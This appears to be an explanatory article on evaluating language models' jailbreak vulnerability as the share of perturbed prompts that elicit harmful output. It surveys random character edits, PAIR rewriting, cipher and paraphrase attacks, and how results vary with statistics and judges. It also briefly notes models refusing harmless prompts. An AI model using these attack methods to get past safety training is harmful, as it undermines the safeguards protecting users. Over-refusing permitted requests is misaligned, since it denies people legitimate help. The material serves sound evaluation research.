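# Measuring a model's vulnerability to adversarial inputs as the share of nearby inputs that elicit harmful output

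## What the rate is and what goes into it

The harmful share of a request is the probability that a language model gives a harmful answer to a randomly altered version of that request. Evaluators estimate it to measure how vulnerable a model is to adversarial inputs, which are inputs chosen or changed to make the model misbehave. An evaluator takes a harmful request, such as one for help setting up a phishing website, makes 1,000 versions with a few characters changed in each, and sends each version to the model once. If 12 of the answers are harmful, the estimated harmful share is 1.2%.

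The 1.2% depends on the model and on how the evaluator altered the request, ran the model and labelled the answers. A second evaluator testing the same model on the same request could get 0.1% or 10% without making a mistake.

A prompt is the text a user sends to a model. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful prompts, and a jailbreak is a way around the refusal. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of these attacks, defines a jailbreak as a transformation of a prompt that a safety-trained model would normally refuse. The jailbreak succeeds if the answer fulfils the intent of the original prompt. Some jailbreaks take skill and many hours, but random edits that take neither can also work. In *Stochastic Monkeys at Play*, Vega, Huang and colleagues (2024) made 25 random edits, such as swapping or deleting a few characters, to each of 450 harmful prompts. This raised the success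 rate on the Llama 3, Phi 3 and Qwen 2 models by up to 11 to 21 percentage points.

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt. It writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one token according to those probabilities and appends it to the text. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, write the probability of a whole answer as the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a prompt determines a probability distribution over answers rather than a single answer. A setting called temperature controls how often the software draws less likely tokens. In one of the paper's examples, the same model given the same prompt produced no harmful answers at temperature 0.7 and four at temperature 1.0.

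A judge then labels the answers. It may be a person, a list of forbidden words, or another model trained for the task.

### The harmful share

Write x for the original request and N(x) for the rule that draws an altered version x′ of it. The model answers x′ with a text y. The harm criterion h(x, y) equals 1 if y is harmful as a response to x, and 0 otherwise. The harmful share is then

S(x) = P[h(x, y) = 1], with x′ drawn from N(x) and y drawn from the model's answers to x′.

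Chance enters twice, once in drawing the version and once in drawing the answer. The share averages over both. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, keeps the two layers apart by giving each altered prompt its own success probability and then taking the mean over alterations:

S(x) = Σ N(x′ | x) · p(x′),

where p(x′) is the per-prompt success probability, the chance that this one version yields harmful output when the model answers it once. A share of 1.2% can arise because every version has a 1.2% chance of working. It can equally arise because 12 versions in every 1,000 always work and the others never do. For someone trying to repair the model these are very different situations, and S(x) is the same number in both.

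The criterion compares the answer with x, not x′. Vega and colleagues follow this rule throughout, and Xu and colleagues justify it by noting that an alteration can change the wording so much that the altered text no longer shows what the attacker wanted. The rule also works in the model's favour. If deleting a few letters turns a dangerous question into a harmless one and the model answers the harmless one, h should be 0.

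Anyone who reports a harmful share has made four choices, whether or not they write them down.

The rate depends partly on the neighbourhood, the set of inputs that count as close to a given input x. A 100-character request, with 94 other printable characters available at each position, has 9,400 versions with exactly one character replaced and about 43.7 million with exactly two replaced. If the neighbourhood consists of all rewordings with the same meaning, nobody can list them all.

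The input distribution is chosen separately from the set of inputs, and it can change the rate even when the model and the set stay the same. Suppose the set contains every version of an input with one or two characters replaced, and that one-character versions never elicit harmful output while two-character versions do so 1% of the time. If an evaluator gives every version the same chance, almost all draws will be two-character versions, and the rate will be about 1%. If the evaluator first chooses between one and two replacements with equal probability, the rate will be 0.5%.

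The rate also depends on the settings used to generate the answers. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, list the system prompt (standing instructions that the operator places before the user's text), the temperature, the rule for picking tokens and the maximum length of the answer. The available settings differ on recent commercial models. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, warns in its *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores any temperature the user sets. According to Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5*, that model always reasons before it answers, and users control how much through an effort setting that defaults to medium. Safety classifiers, separate programs that can decline a request, run alongside it, and customers can have declined requests sent automatically to a different model.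 If they do, some of the 1,000 answers may come from a model other than the one named in the report, in which case S(x) describes a service with particular settings more than a set of trained weights.

The last choice is the harm criterion. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the criterion an evaluator intends from the judge used as a proxy for it, and the judge makes errors.

### Estimand and estimate

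Once all four choices are made, S(x) is a definite but unknown number. It is the estimand, the quantity being estimated. The 12 out of 1,000 is an estimate of it, and another 1,000 draws might well give 9 or 17. *Lumos* (2025), a system for certifying language models, uses the usual statistical method. It draws N prompts independently from the stated distribution, counts the k answers that have the property of interest, and uses N and k to compute an interval that contains the true probability with a chosen confidence. For 12 in 1,000, a standard exact method (Clopper-Pearson) gives a 95% interval from about 0.6% to 2.1%.

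That interval covers only sampling error. If the evaluator chose an odd neighbourhood or an inaccurate judge, more draws will only narrow the interval around an estimate of the wrong quantity. Chouldechova and colleagues compare the situation to a clinical trial that measures three-year survival under one treatment and two-year survival under another, a mismatch that a larger sample can't fix.

It is also easy to report a rate without stating the estimand, the quantity it is meant to estimate. *New Report*, the 2026 guidance on the statistics of AI evaluation from NIST, the US standards agency, points out that a benchmark score can estimate either how well a model does on the test items or how well it would do on the larger population of items like them. The uncertainty is larger for the population. Similarly, the 1.2% may refer to the 1,000 versions sent, to the whole neighbourhood of this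 request, or to harmful requests in general. The test is a sample of only one from that last group, because all the versions come from the same request.

### Attack success rate

Most published figures on jailbreaks are attack success rates (ASRs), which are usually not harmful shares. Chouldechova and colleagues observe that evaluators measure the fraction of goals that attackers reach, rather than the fraction of attacks that succeed, as the name suggests. A goal is typically one harmful request from a fixed list, and the rule for deciding whether it has been reached varies from study to study.

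In one special case, the ASR is the mean of S(x) over the queries. This happens when the attacker makes one attempt per query and draws it from N(x), judge errors aside. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes each attempt as a chain in which the attacker draws an altered prompt, the model draws an answer, and the judge compares the answer with the original query. Each query has its own probability of success per attempt, which is S(x) when the attacker draws from N(x) and the judge makes no errors. The mean doesn't show how much S(x) varies between queries. An ASR of 1% on 100 queries fits a model with a share of 1% on every query, but it also fits a model that always produces harmful output on one query and never on the other 99.

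When attackers get several tries per request, their chance of getting at least one harmful answer quickly rises above the harmful share. A request with a harmful share of 1.2% yields at least one harmful answer in 392 independent tries about 99% of the time. The number 392 comes from a published comparison, found by Chouldechova and colleagues, in which one attack scored 0.89 with 392 answers per request and its rival scored 0.31 with a single answer.

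An ASR depends on more than the number of tries, so the same attack on the same model can have several correct ASRs. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ran PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request, against the open model Mistral-7B on 100 harmful requests. The ASR was 69% at the best of nine settings and averaged 39.7% across all nine. At the deepest setting, the attack succeeded on 88% of the requests with at least one of the three instruction templates.

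Results for newer models also depend on the kind of attack. The Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence tested three Anthropic models (Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1) on 7,826 harmful requests in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026). Among the prompts each model answered, a search that adapts to earlier answers succeeded on 9.7% to 12.1%, depending on the model, while one-shot persuasion succeeded on 0.7% to 9.5%. The three models look about equally safe under the adaptive search, but one looks more than ten times safer than another under one-shot persuasion. Neither set of rates measures the share of inputs near any single request that elicit harmful output.

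### Worst-case robustness

A model is robust in the worst case if no input in the neighbourhood yields harmful output, so a single bad input, however rare, means the model is not robust in this sense.

Suppose that, of the 43.7 million versions of a 100-character request with two characters replaced, 44 always produce a harmful answer and the rest never do. If every version is equally likely, the harmful share is about one in a million. A test of 1,000 random versions has a 99.9% chance of finding no harmful answers, and an evaluator would need about three million draws for a 95% chance of finding one. The model still fails the worst-case test, as it would if only one version produced a harmful answer.

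The definition needs some adjustment for models that sample their answers. Nazeri and colleagues note that the probability of a harmful answer to a fixed prompt may be extremely small but is rarely exactly zero. Under a strict reading, almost every model therefore fails on almost every prompt. A usable requirement caps this probability for each prompt, for example by requiring that no version in the neighbourhood produce harmful output more than once in 10,000 answers.

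Testers who care about the worst case search for bad inputs instead of sampling at random. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says that AISI found universal jailbreaks, techniques that override a model's safeguards across a range of harmful requests, in every system it tested, though the expert time needed is rising for some models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, withstood every attack FAR.AI ran, with no universal jailbreak found below an estimated cost of $14,000. That is good evidence about what an attacker must spend, but it does not establish that no such jailbreak exists. Universal jailbreaks can also be far longer and stranger than a request with two changed characters, so finding one shows a worst-case failure only for a neighbourhood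 wide enough to include it.

### Where the idea came from

The harmful share comes from work on image classifiers and other neural networks that give a fixed output for each input. Researchers who wanted guarantees about such networks used to ask whether any input in a given region violates a stated property, such as keeping the right label on a slightly changed picture. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) criticized this question because finding a violation doesn't show how robust the network otherwise is, and proving that there are none takes too much computation for large networks.

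"A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness" measures the probability that a network violates a given property. The measure needs a distribution p over inputs and a function s that is zero or positive exactly when the network violates the property. For a classifier, s can be the highest score of any wrong label minus the score of the right one. The measure is then the probability that s(X) ≥ 0 when X is drawn from p. The paper writes this probability as an integral and estimates it with a simulation method for rare events. A value of zero corresponds to the older notion of a verified network, and any higher value gives the degree of failure.

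Other researchers adopted the approach. In *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, Zhao (2025) contrasts the older question of whether a bad input exists with the newer one of what proportion of inputs are bad. Zhao lists 15 papers since 2019 that estimate some version of this proportion. Nearly all concern image classification, though one from 2024 changes characters in the prompts of an image generator. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) still uses the integral of Webb and colleagues, under the name "probabilistic vulnerability".

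Moving the measure to language models added the second layer of chance, since a classifier gives the same picture the same label every time. It also made violations harder to recognise, because spotting a harmful answer takes a judge, not just a program that checks labels. Webb and colleagues justified using a probability by arguing that most applications tolerate some risk, and *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark for the probabilistic measure, repeats this argument. It holds for a camera in bad weather, where disturbances arrive more or less at random. Zhao ties the worst-case view to malicious settings and recommends the probabilistic view mainly for benign ones. Jailbreaking is malicious by definition, and an attacker can search for the 44 bad versions among the 43.7 million, so the case for tolerating a small share needs further argument before it applies there.

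## Which inputs count as nearby and how they are drawn

One simple neighbourhood is the set of all versions of a 100-character request with two characters replaced. Its members are easy to count and to draw at random. Evaluators often use neighbourhoods that are harder to define. The main kinds are numerical noise of limited size, random character edits, rewordings with the same meaning, and the settings of an attack template. Each needs a measure of distance and a rule for drawing inputs.

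### Noise on images and embeddings

A computer stores a colour picture as a list of numbers, three for each pixel. Researchers usually compare two pictures with an Lp distance. For p = 2, this is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two lists, and for p = ∞, it is the largest difference at any one position. The neighbourhood is the ball of all pictures within a distance ε of the original. According to the literature review in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), research on adversarial training for image classifiers studies these balls.

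A ball has a volume, so drawing uniformly from it means that regions of equal volume are equally likely. A color picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, and in that many dimensions only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the volume of an L2 ball lies within 99% of its radius. Almost every uniform draw therefore has noise of a size close to the maximum, ε. If an evaluator instead picks the size of the noise uniformly between zero and ε, and then a random direction, about half of the pictures will have noise smaller than ε/2. Both methods fit the description "random noise of size up to ε".

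A limit on pixel distance excludes changes that people barely notice but that alter many pixel values at once, such as shifting the whole picture by one pixel. Random noise is also equally likely to point in any direction, while an attacker can bias the noise towards directions that cause errors.

Language models first replace each token with an embedding, a list of up to several thousand numbers. Researchers can add noise to these lists, so the nearby inputs again form a ball with a volume. But real tokens are isolated points, so almost nothing in the ball corresponds to text that a user could type. Only someone with direct access to the model's computation can feed it the rest. The scale of the embeddings also differs between models, so the same ε may be tiny for one and huge for another.

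### Why text has no natural distance

No text lies a tenth of the way between two others, so someone has to decide what to count, and the obvious candidates disagree.

Edit distance is the number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. "How do I treat a cut?" and "How do I treat a cat?" are one edit apart but ask about different things, while "What should I do about a small wound?" is more than twenty edits from the first question and asks nearly the same thing. A single edit can therefore change the correct answer, but much earlier work on language models kept to small changes and, as *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* notes, assumed that these left the answer unchanged.

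A sentence encoder can measure how close texts are in meaning. It is a separate model that gives each text one embedding, with similar embeddings for texts of similar meaning. The distance depends on the encoder used, so two encoders can rank the same two rewordings differently by closeness to the original. An encoder can also place texts on the same topic close together even when their aims are opposite.

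*Position* (2025) argues that research on adversarial inputs to language models is making no progress, partly because its problems are less clearly defined than older ones. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) lists what a formal definition needs: the possible inputs and outputs, the attacks allowed, the attacker's goals and the consequences of success. It writes the neighbourhood as B_ε(x), as one might for images, where ε is a length. Text has several incompatible measures of distance, so someone must choose one before ε can be a length there too.

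### Random character edits

The simplest way to measure how close an input is to the original prompt is to count the changed characters. Vega and colleagues made 25 random versions of each prompt for each of six kinds of edit. Three kinds inserted a block of random characters before, after or inside the prompt. The other three replaced, inserted or deleted single characters at scattered positions. The number of changed or added characters was 5% of the prompt's length, rounded down. They chose positions and characters uniformly at random.

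Scaling the number of edits to the prompt's length keeps short prompts readable, but it also puts all versions of a prompt at about the same distance from it. A 100-character prompt always gets five changes. There are about 5.5 × 10¹⁷ ways to replace exactly five of its characters with other printable ones, and the attacker in this study saw 25 of them.

All six kinds of edit randomly changed 5% of the characters, but the gain in compliance ranged from nothing to 16 percentage points. Llama 3 8B complied with 23.6% of the 450 harmful prompts as written. The figure was 23.3% with a random block in front of the prompt, 26.0% with a block after it, 33.8% with scattered replacements and 40.0% with scattered deletions. The figures for the edited prompts are the share of prompts for which at least one, two or three of the 25 versions worked. Vega and colleagues varied this threshold by kind of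 edit to limit judge errors.

Vega and colleagues suspect that the reason is how the edits change the tokens. A block of nonsense before a sentence leaves the sentence's tokens mostly intact, while a letter missing from the middle of a word can split the word into two or three unfamiliar pieces. In line with this, raising the strength from 5% to 10% tended to increase the gains from scattered edits but hardly changed those from blocks.

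A model can be more vulnerable to nearer inputs than to more distant ones. One of the models was a version of Zephyr 7B that its developers had trained to resist adversarial suffixes of 20 tokens. Random suffixes shorter than that succeeded against it more often than those of 20 tokens or more, so testing only long suffixes would have overstated its robustness. It also refused more harmless prompts as the suffix grew, which suggests that it had partly learned to refuse anything followed by a long string of nonsense.

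At the other extreme, edits can be so heavy that the model no longer understands the question. *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026) labels these comprehension failures separately, and they made up 20.6% of 10,500 answers. The unaltered prompts had produced 343 harmful answers. In three of the families of altered prompts, 242, 299 and 235 of these 343 became comprehension failures, and only 67, 34 and 65 became safe responses. If a judge records only "harmful" or "not harmful", widening the neighbourhood to include such heavy edits makes the model look safer when it has only failed to understand the prompts.

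Uniform character edits also leave out most of the ways people change text. Typists hit neighbouring keys and double letters, but they rarely put a caret in the middle of a word. No realistic number of random edits will turn a sentence into a paraphrase of itself.

### What "uniform" means for text

Even for single-character edits, "uniform" sampling can mean different things. An evaluator who deletes one letter of "letter" can sample uniformly over edits, choosing each of the six positions with equal probability. Removing either t gives "leter", so that result has a probability of 2/6 and each of the other four has 1/6. The evaluator can instead sample uniformly over texts by listing the five distinct results and drawing from the list, which gives each a probability of 1/5.

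The alphabet from which replacements are drawn matters more. Vega and colleagues used the 95 printable ASCII characters, which are those on an English keyboard. Unicode has more than 150,000 characters, and a uniform draw from them would produce one of those 95 less than once in a thousand times. Both rules replace five characters at random, but the second mostly inserts symbols from other scripts.

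No list of rewordings exists to sample from, so evaluators ask a language model, the generator, to write them. The input distribution is then whatever the generator produces under its instructions. Generators repeat some wordings, so removing duplicates can change the measured share. Suppose half of a generator's output is one stock paraphrase, which the tested model refuses, and the other half is spread evenly over 100 rarer ones, 10 of which always elicit harmful output. The harmful share is 5%. If the evaluator removes duplicates first, the stock paraphrase counts once and the share becomes 10 out of 101, or 9.9%. Both figures are correct, but only the first accounts for how often the generator produces each wording.

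Some evaluators set the mixture by hand. *PatchBench* (2026), a benchmark for the side effects of repairing jailbreak failures inside a model, pairs each harmful prompt with 19 harmful variants: 10 paraphrases, 2 translations, 3 changes of punctuation, 1 of capitalization, and 3 of spelling or grammar. If every variant counts equally, a model that fails on all translations and nothing else gets a share of 2 in 19, or 10.5%. If the numbers of paraphrases and translations were swapped, the same model would get 52.6%. A fixed mixture at least makes the weights public, so others can repeat the test or change the weights.

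### Rewordings that keep the meaning

The most detailed study of rewordings comes from Google DeepMind. Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2024), in *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, defined the neighbourhood of a request x as

T(x, ε) = {x′ : x′ is natural, and 1 − cos(Enc(x), Enc(x′)) < ε}.

Enc is a sentence encoder. The cosine of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and smaller when they diverge. A prompt is "natural" if it could plausibly occur in ordinary training text, which rules out the nonsense strings and elaborate role-play that many jailbreaks rely on.

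The definition specifies which prompts count as nearby but not how to draw them, and the study used two generators. The first used GPT-4o to paraphrase the harmful request. The second used GPT-4o to write questions that would fit existing harmful answers to the request. Neither generator enforced the radius ε or was told to get past a model's safeguards. Each produced about 1,000 questions for each of 100 harmful requests. The results below are for models running at temperature 0.

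| Model | Harmful answers per 1,000 questions: paraphrases | Harmful answers per 1,000 questions: written from answers | Requests with at least one success: paraphrases | Requests with at least one success: written from answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22 | 36 | 67% | 89% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 15 | 19 | 53% | 91% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 25 | 45 | 68% | 89% |
| GPT-3.5 | 264 | 123 | 92% | 99% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 182 | 71 | 88% | 96% |
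| Mistral 7B | 357 | 95 | 91% | 97% |

GPT-4o looks more vulnerable to the questions written from answers, with a mean share of 3.6% against 2.2% for paraphrases. GPT-3.5 looks more vulnerable to paraphrases, at 26% against 12%. Whether GPT-3.5 or Mistral 7B looks more vulnerable also depends on which generator is used. Addepalli and colleagues suggest that these differences depend on how each model responds to the original requests. The first three models in the table refused every original request, possibly because their developers had used those requests in training, while the last three answered 11% to 35% of them. A paraphrase stays close to the original, so it tends to get the same result, whether that is a refusal or an answer. The questions written from answers differ more from the original, so they work better than paraphrases on a model that has learned to refuse the originals and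 worse on one that hasn't.

The two halves of the table are easy to confuse. In the paper, at least one of about 1,000 questions worked for about 90% of the original requests, but GPT-4o gave harmful answers to fewer than 4% of the questions themselves. The published summary of Addepalli's talk on the work, *LLM Safety Training & Semantically Related Natural Prompts* (2025), instead says that GPT-4o complied with over 90% of the reworded requests.

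A thousand of the second generator's questions also estimate a share less precisely than a thousand independent draws would. The generator had on average only 26 different answers per request to work from, and questions written from the same answer probably resemble each other. The results were very uneven across requests. For GPT-4o and paraphrases, the mean number of successes was 22, with a standard deviation of 60, so a minority of requests accounts for most of the successes.

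Addepalli and colleagues found that the success rate against GPT-3.5 fell as they required greater similarity to the original, though it was still close to 80% at a cosine similarity of 0.7. Part of that fall occurs because the rate counts requests with at least one success, and a stricter cut-off leaves fewer questions to try. Reporting the share of questions that elicited harmful output at each level of similarity would have separated the effect of having fewer questions from the effect of similarity itself.

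The choice of model to write the rewordings seems to matter less than the instructions it is given. When Addepalli and colleagues replaced the models in both generators with versions of Gemini, the successes per 1,000 questions against Gemma 2 9B rose from 15 to 18 for paraphrases and stayed at 19 for questions written from answers. *PatchBench* also reports stable results after switching the generator from Mistral Large to GPT-4o. These are only a few checks on a few models, but they suggest that evaluators should report the instructions as carefully as the name of the generator.

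Measuring the effect of rewording requires the same starting requests in the original and reworded sets. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese safety benchmark, found that Kimi-K2.5 gave unsafe answers to 1.9% of plain queries and 30.1% of transformed ones. For Qwen3.5, the figures were 0.9% and 11.7%. The paper warns against attributing the gap to the transformations, because nine of them apply only to queries phrased as statements, so statements are more common in the transformed set. If models answer harmful statements more readily than harmful questions, some of the gap would appear without any transformation.

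### Paraphrases of harmless prompts

Researchers can also use paraphrases to study unwarranted refusals. In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) took 2,000 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones and generated five paraphrases of each. They kept a paraphrase in their collection, ParaGuard, if its cosine similarity to the original was at least 0.60, it did not share too many characters with the original, and automatic safety scores put it in a middle range. The 0.60 threshold is not comparable to the 0.7 in the DeepMind study because the two studies used different encoders.

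ParaGuard measures inconsistent refusal, not harmful output. For each prompt the model refused, the test finds the five most similar prompts it answered. It then computes a score from differences in token embeddings, token probabilities and how predictable each text is to the model. The confusion rate is the proportion of refused prompts with a score of at least 0.75.

Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B each refused about 4.7% of the prompts, but their confusion rates were 40.9% and 0.4%. Anonto and colleagues conclude that two models can refuse equally often and still differ greatly in how consistently they treat similar prompts. The principle is sound, but much of this gap comes from the choice of threshold. The average scores were 0.737 and 0.670, with standard deviations under 0.04. The 0.75 cut-off is just above the first average and far above the second, which turns a modest difference in scores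 into a roughly hundredfold difference in confusion rates.

The search for similar prompts covers the whole collection, so the neighbours found for a refused prompt may be paraphrases of a different prompt. Counting how many of the 2,000 groups of paraphrases contain both answers and refusals would measure consistency directly.

### Settings of an attack template

Some neighbourhoods consist of one request placed in different frames. At IBM Research, Machado, Macedo and colleagues (2025) tested seven open models on 520 harmful requests for *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations*. They switched three parts of the prompt on or off: a system prompt that asks for caution, an instruction about how to begin the answer, and an attack. They used four attacks, including Best-of-N sampling, which keeps trying random variations. The natural distance between two configurations is the number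 of switches that differ. The researchers compared fixed configurations rather than drawing them at random. They used a Mann-Whitney test to check whether the judge's harm scores tended to be higher in one configuration than in another.

The study also tested whether the kind of safety training mattered. Two versions of Zephyr 7B allow a close comparison. One learned by imitating example answers (supervised fine-tuning, SFT), and the other was then also trained on pairs of better and worse answers (direct preference optimization, DPO). An attack that appends a string of odd tokens succeeded 95% of the time against the SFT version and 19% of the time against the DPO version. Without the one-sentence instruction about how to begin, the rates were 54% and 33%, so the apparent advantage of DPO fell from 76 percentage points to 21.

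The same sentence mattered even more under an attack that encodes the request, where removing it cut the success rate against the SFT version from 96% to 0%. Encoding sometimes made the attack less effective. Against the DPO version, 11.7% of encoded requests succeeded, compared with 20% of the same requests in plain text. Machado and colleagues conclude that a success rate from a single configuration can mislead, and these numbers support that conclusion. But statistical significance doesn't determine how to combine the configurations, because averaging over them requires weights that the set of switches doesn't provide.

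Maple and colleagues propose two numbers to report next to the best rate. Take a set of variants of one attack and run each on the same list of requests. The Variant Sensitivity Measure is

VSM = (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR.

The measure is 0 if all variants succeed equally often and approaches 1 if a single variant accounts for nearly all the successes. Union Coverage (UC) is the fraction of requests on which at least one variant succeeds.

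Suppose there are ten requests and three variants. Variant A succeeds on requests 1 to 6, variant B on 5, 6 and 7, and variant C on 1, 2 and 8. The ASRs are 60%, 30% and 30%, with a mean of 40%, so the VSM is (60 − 40)/60 = 0.33. At least one variant succeeds on each of requests 1 to 8, so the UC is 80%.

If a request's neighbourhood consists of its three variants, each equally probable, then request 1 has a harmful share of 2/3, request 3 a share of 1/3 and request 9 a share of 0. The mean ASR is the average share over all ten requests, which is 40%, and Union Coverage is the proportion of requests whose share is above zero. Most papers report the best ASR, which is neither the average share nor that proportion.

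The nine PAIR settings tried on Mistral-7B have a VSM of 0.425. Maple and colleagues also tested 36 combinations of two settings for an attack that writes requests in a cipher. On Mistral-7B, the best combination reached 81%, the mean was 15.9%, the VSM was 0.80 and the UC was 100%. On Llama-3.1-8B, the best combination reached only 17%, but the UC was 43%.

They argue that an attacker can try several variants, and that a developer who fixes only the best one will leave requests exposed. This is their answer to the objection that the best rate is the right one to report because it shows what an attacker can do. Union Coverage supports their argument well. The VSM is more fragile, because its mean depends on which variants the evaluator includes. Adding a fourth variant that never works to the example raises the VSM from 0.33 to 0.5, although the attack is just as dangerous as before.

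The cipher results show the same thing on real data. Fifteen of the 36 combinations never succeeded against Mistral-7B. The six most successful all use the same value of the first setting, which leaves all 26 letters unchanged, so the model in effect reads plain text. Their success rates average 65.7%, and their VSM is 0.19 instead of 0.80. Much of the high sensitivity may therefore arise because a small model can't read the cipher.

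Union Coverage has its own weakness, since it can only grow as evaluators add variants. PAIR's rewriting model samples its text, so repeating the same setting might succeed on requests where the first run failed. The study ran each setting only once, so there is no way to tell how much of the growth comes from variety and how much from extra tries.

### Whether a softer wording is a milder request

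A critic can object that rewording a request changes what is being requested, an objection that mostly doesn't apply to random typing errors. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, found that one model answered 52.6% of a set of harmful requests in indirect wording and 1.9% in blunt wording. The critic can reply that the indirect versions are different, milder requests that the model was right to answer, so they shouldn't count as nearby inputs.

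The usual reply is that harm is judged against the original request, so a merely milder answer would not count. Karne graded answers this way for the 344 requests that the model refused when they were worded bluntly but answered when they were worded more softly. Of these, 297 (86%) received at least one answer that counted as harmful, so it is hard to attribute most of the effect to milder content.

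Addepalli and colleagues instead showed the judge the new question but not the original. One original request was for a social media post explaining how to bribe a university official. One generated question that counted as a success was about the part an employee's relative plays in such bribery. An answer to that question could be improper and still be of little use to someone who wanted the post. The shares in the table above may therefore include answers that would not count as harmful responses to the original requests.

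Grading against the original prompt also works only if the judge detects how the reworded request differs from it. In an example from Vega and colleagues, the original prompt asks for an insulting comment. PAIR reworded it as a request for an unbiased critic's view that was not blatantly insulting, and the model responded with what reads as constructive criticism. Their judge had the original prompt but still marked the answer as a success.

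Grading also leaves part of the objection unanswered. Many people who ask how a certain fraud works are worried about becoming its victims, while few of those who ask for help committing it are. A developer might reasonably want a model to answer the first request and refuse the second, even if the answers overlap. Grading against the original request establishes that the output is harmful in the wrong hands, but whether the model should have refused that wording depends on who is likely to use it. An evaluator who puts both wordings in one neighbourhood assumes that the model should refuse both or neither.

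## Chance in the model's own answers

The harmful share averages over two sources of chance, the version drawn and the answer the model gives to it. One answer per version isn't enough to separate them, but a second answer helps. In the earlier example, 1,000 versions had a harmful share of 1.2%. If 12 versions always elicit harmful output and the others never do, both answers to a version will always get the same label. If every version has a 1.2% chance of eliciting harmful output, about 24 versions will get one harmful and one harmless answer, and probably none will get two harmful ones.

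Many tests collect only one answer to each prompt. *Brittlebench* (2026), a benchmark of how much models' scores depend on the wording of a prompt, ran each altered question once. Random differences between runs therefore count as effects of the wording, a limitation the paper acknowledges.

### How many prompts and how many answers

Suppose an evaluator draws m altered prompts and collects r answers to each. The estimate Ŝ is the fraction of all mr answers that are harmful, which equals the average of the harmful fractions for the m prompts. The variance of Ŝ is therefore 1/m times the variance of a single prompt's fraction.

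For a prompt with success probability p, the fraction varies around p with variance p(1 − p)/r. The law of total variance splits the overall variance of the fraction into the variance of p between prompts and the average variance within prompts. Dividing both by m gives

Var(Ŝ) = Var(p)/m + E[p(1 − p)]/(mr).

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives this decomposition for language model benchmarks in general. Adding prompts shrinks both terms, but sampling more answers per prompt shrinks only the second.

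Suppose that 5% of prompts always elicit harmful output and the rest never do. Then Var(p) is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, and the second term is zero because no prompt gives mixed results. With 50 prompts and 100 answers each, the standard error is √(0.0475/50), or 3.1 percentage points. With 5,000 prompts and one answer each, it is 0.31 points. Both designs use 5,000 answers, but in the first, 99 of the 100 answers to each prompt add no information. An evaluator who treated all 5,000 as independent would report a standard error ten times too small.

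Suppose instead that every prompt has a 5% chance of eliciting harmful output. Var(p) is then zero, so all the variance comes from the second term, and both designs have a standard error of 0.31 points. With one answer per prompt, the two terms always add up to S(1 − S)/m, however the variance is split between prompts and answers. The single-answer design is therefore a safe way to estimate the share, but it leaves the split unknown.

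All this assumes that new prompts cost nothing, which is nearly true of random character edits. It isn't true of prompts that a person writes or that a long search produces. If a prompt costs c times as much as an answer, the best number of answers per prompt is

r* = √(c · E[p(1 − p)] / Var(p)),

according to Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*. They tested 16 models on 99 coding problems, with five runs of each problem at temperature 0.3. The ratio of the two variances was about 0.28, so a problem that costs as much as 100 answers would justify about five runs. On average, 80% of problems had the same result in all five runs, and even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the typical model's confidence interval by only 14%. Refusals at higher temperatures may well behave differently, but an evaluator can estimate the ratio from a pilot with two or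 three answers per prompt.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that when two models are compared on the same questions, chance in the answers usually outweighs differences between questions, because much of the difference in difficulty cancels out. On HumanEval, a set of 164 coding questions, pairing the questions and averaging repeated answers reduced the smallest difference that would typically reach significance from 11 percentage points to between 2 and 4. An evaluator comparing two models' harmful shares should therefore send both the same prompts and repeat them, while one estimating the share itself should spend the money on new prompts.

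The number of repeats can vary between prompts. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, describes a method from the UK's AISI that stops repeating an item once its estimate is precise enough, and stops more cautiously when successes are rare. In nine validation settings, the method cut the number of planned runs by 57% to 97% without changing the overall conclusions.

### Temperature and seeds

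Setting the temperature to 0 removes the second term because the software then always picks the most likely token (greedy decoding), but Miller advises against this unless the evaluator wants to study the model at temperature 0. In one of Miller's examples, a model answers true-or-false questions with a single token, and its chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. At temperature 0, every chance above one half becomes 1 and every chance below it becomes 0, which triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4. Greedy decoding can also change the average. If every version of a request has a 5% chance of harmful output and the first token decides the outcome, the model refuses every time at temperature 0, and the measured share falls from 5% to 0.

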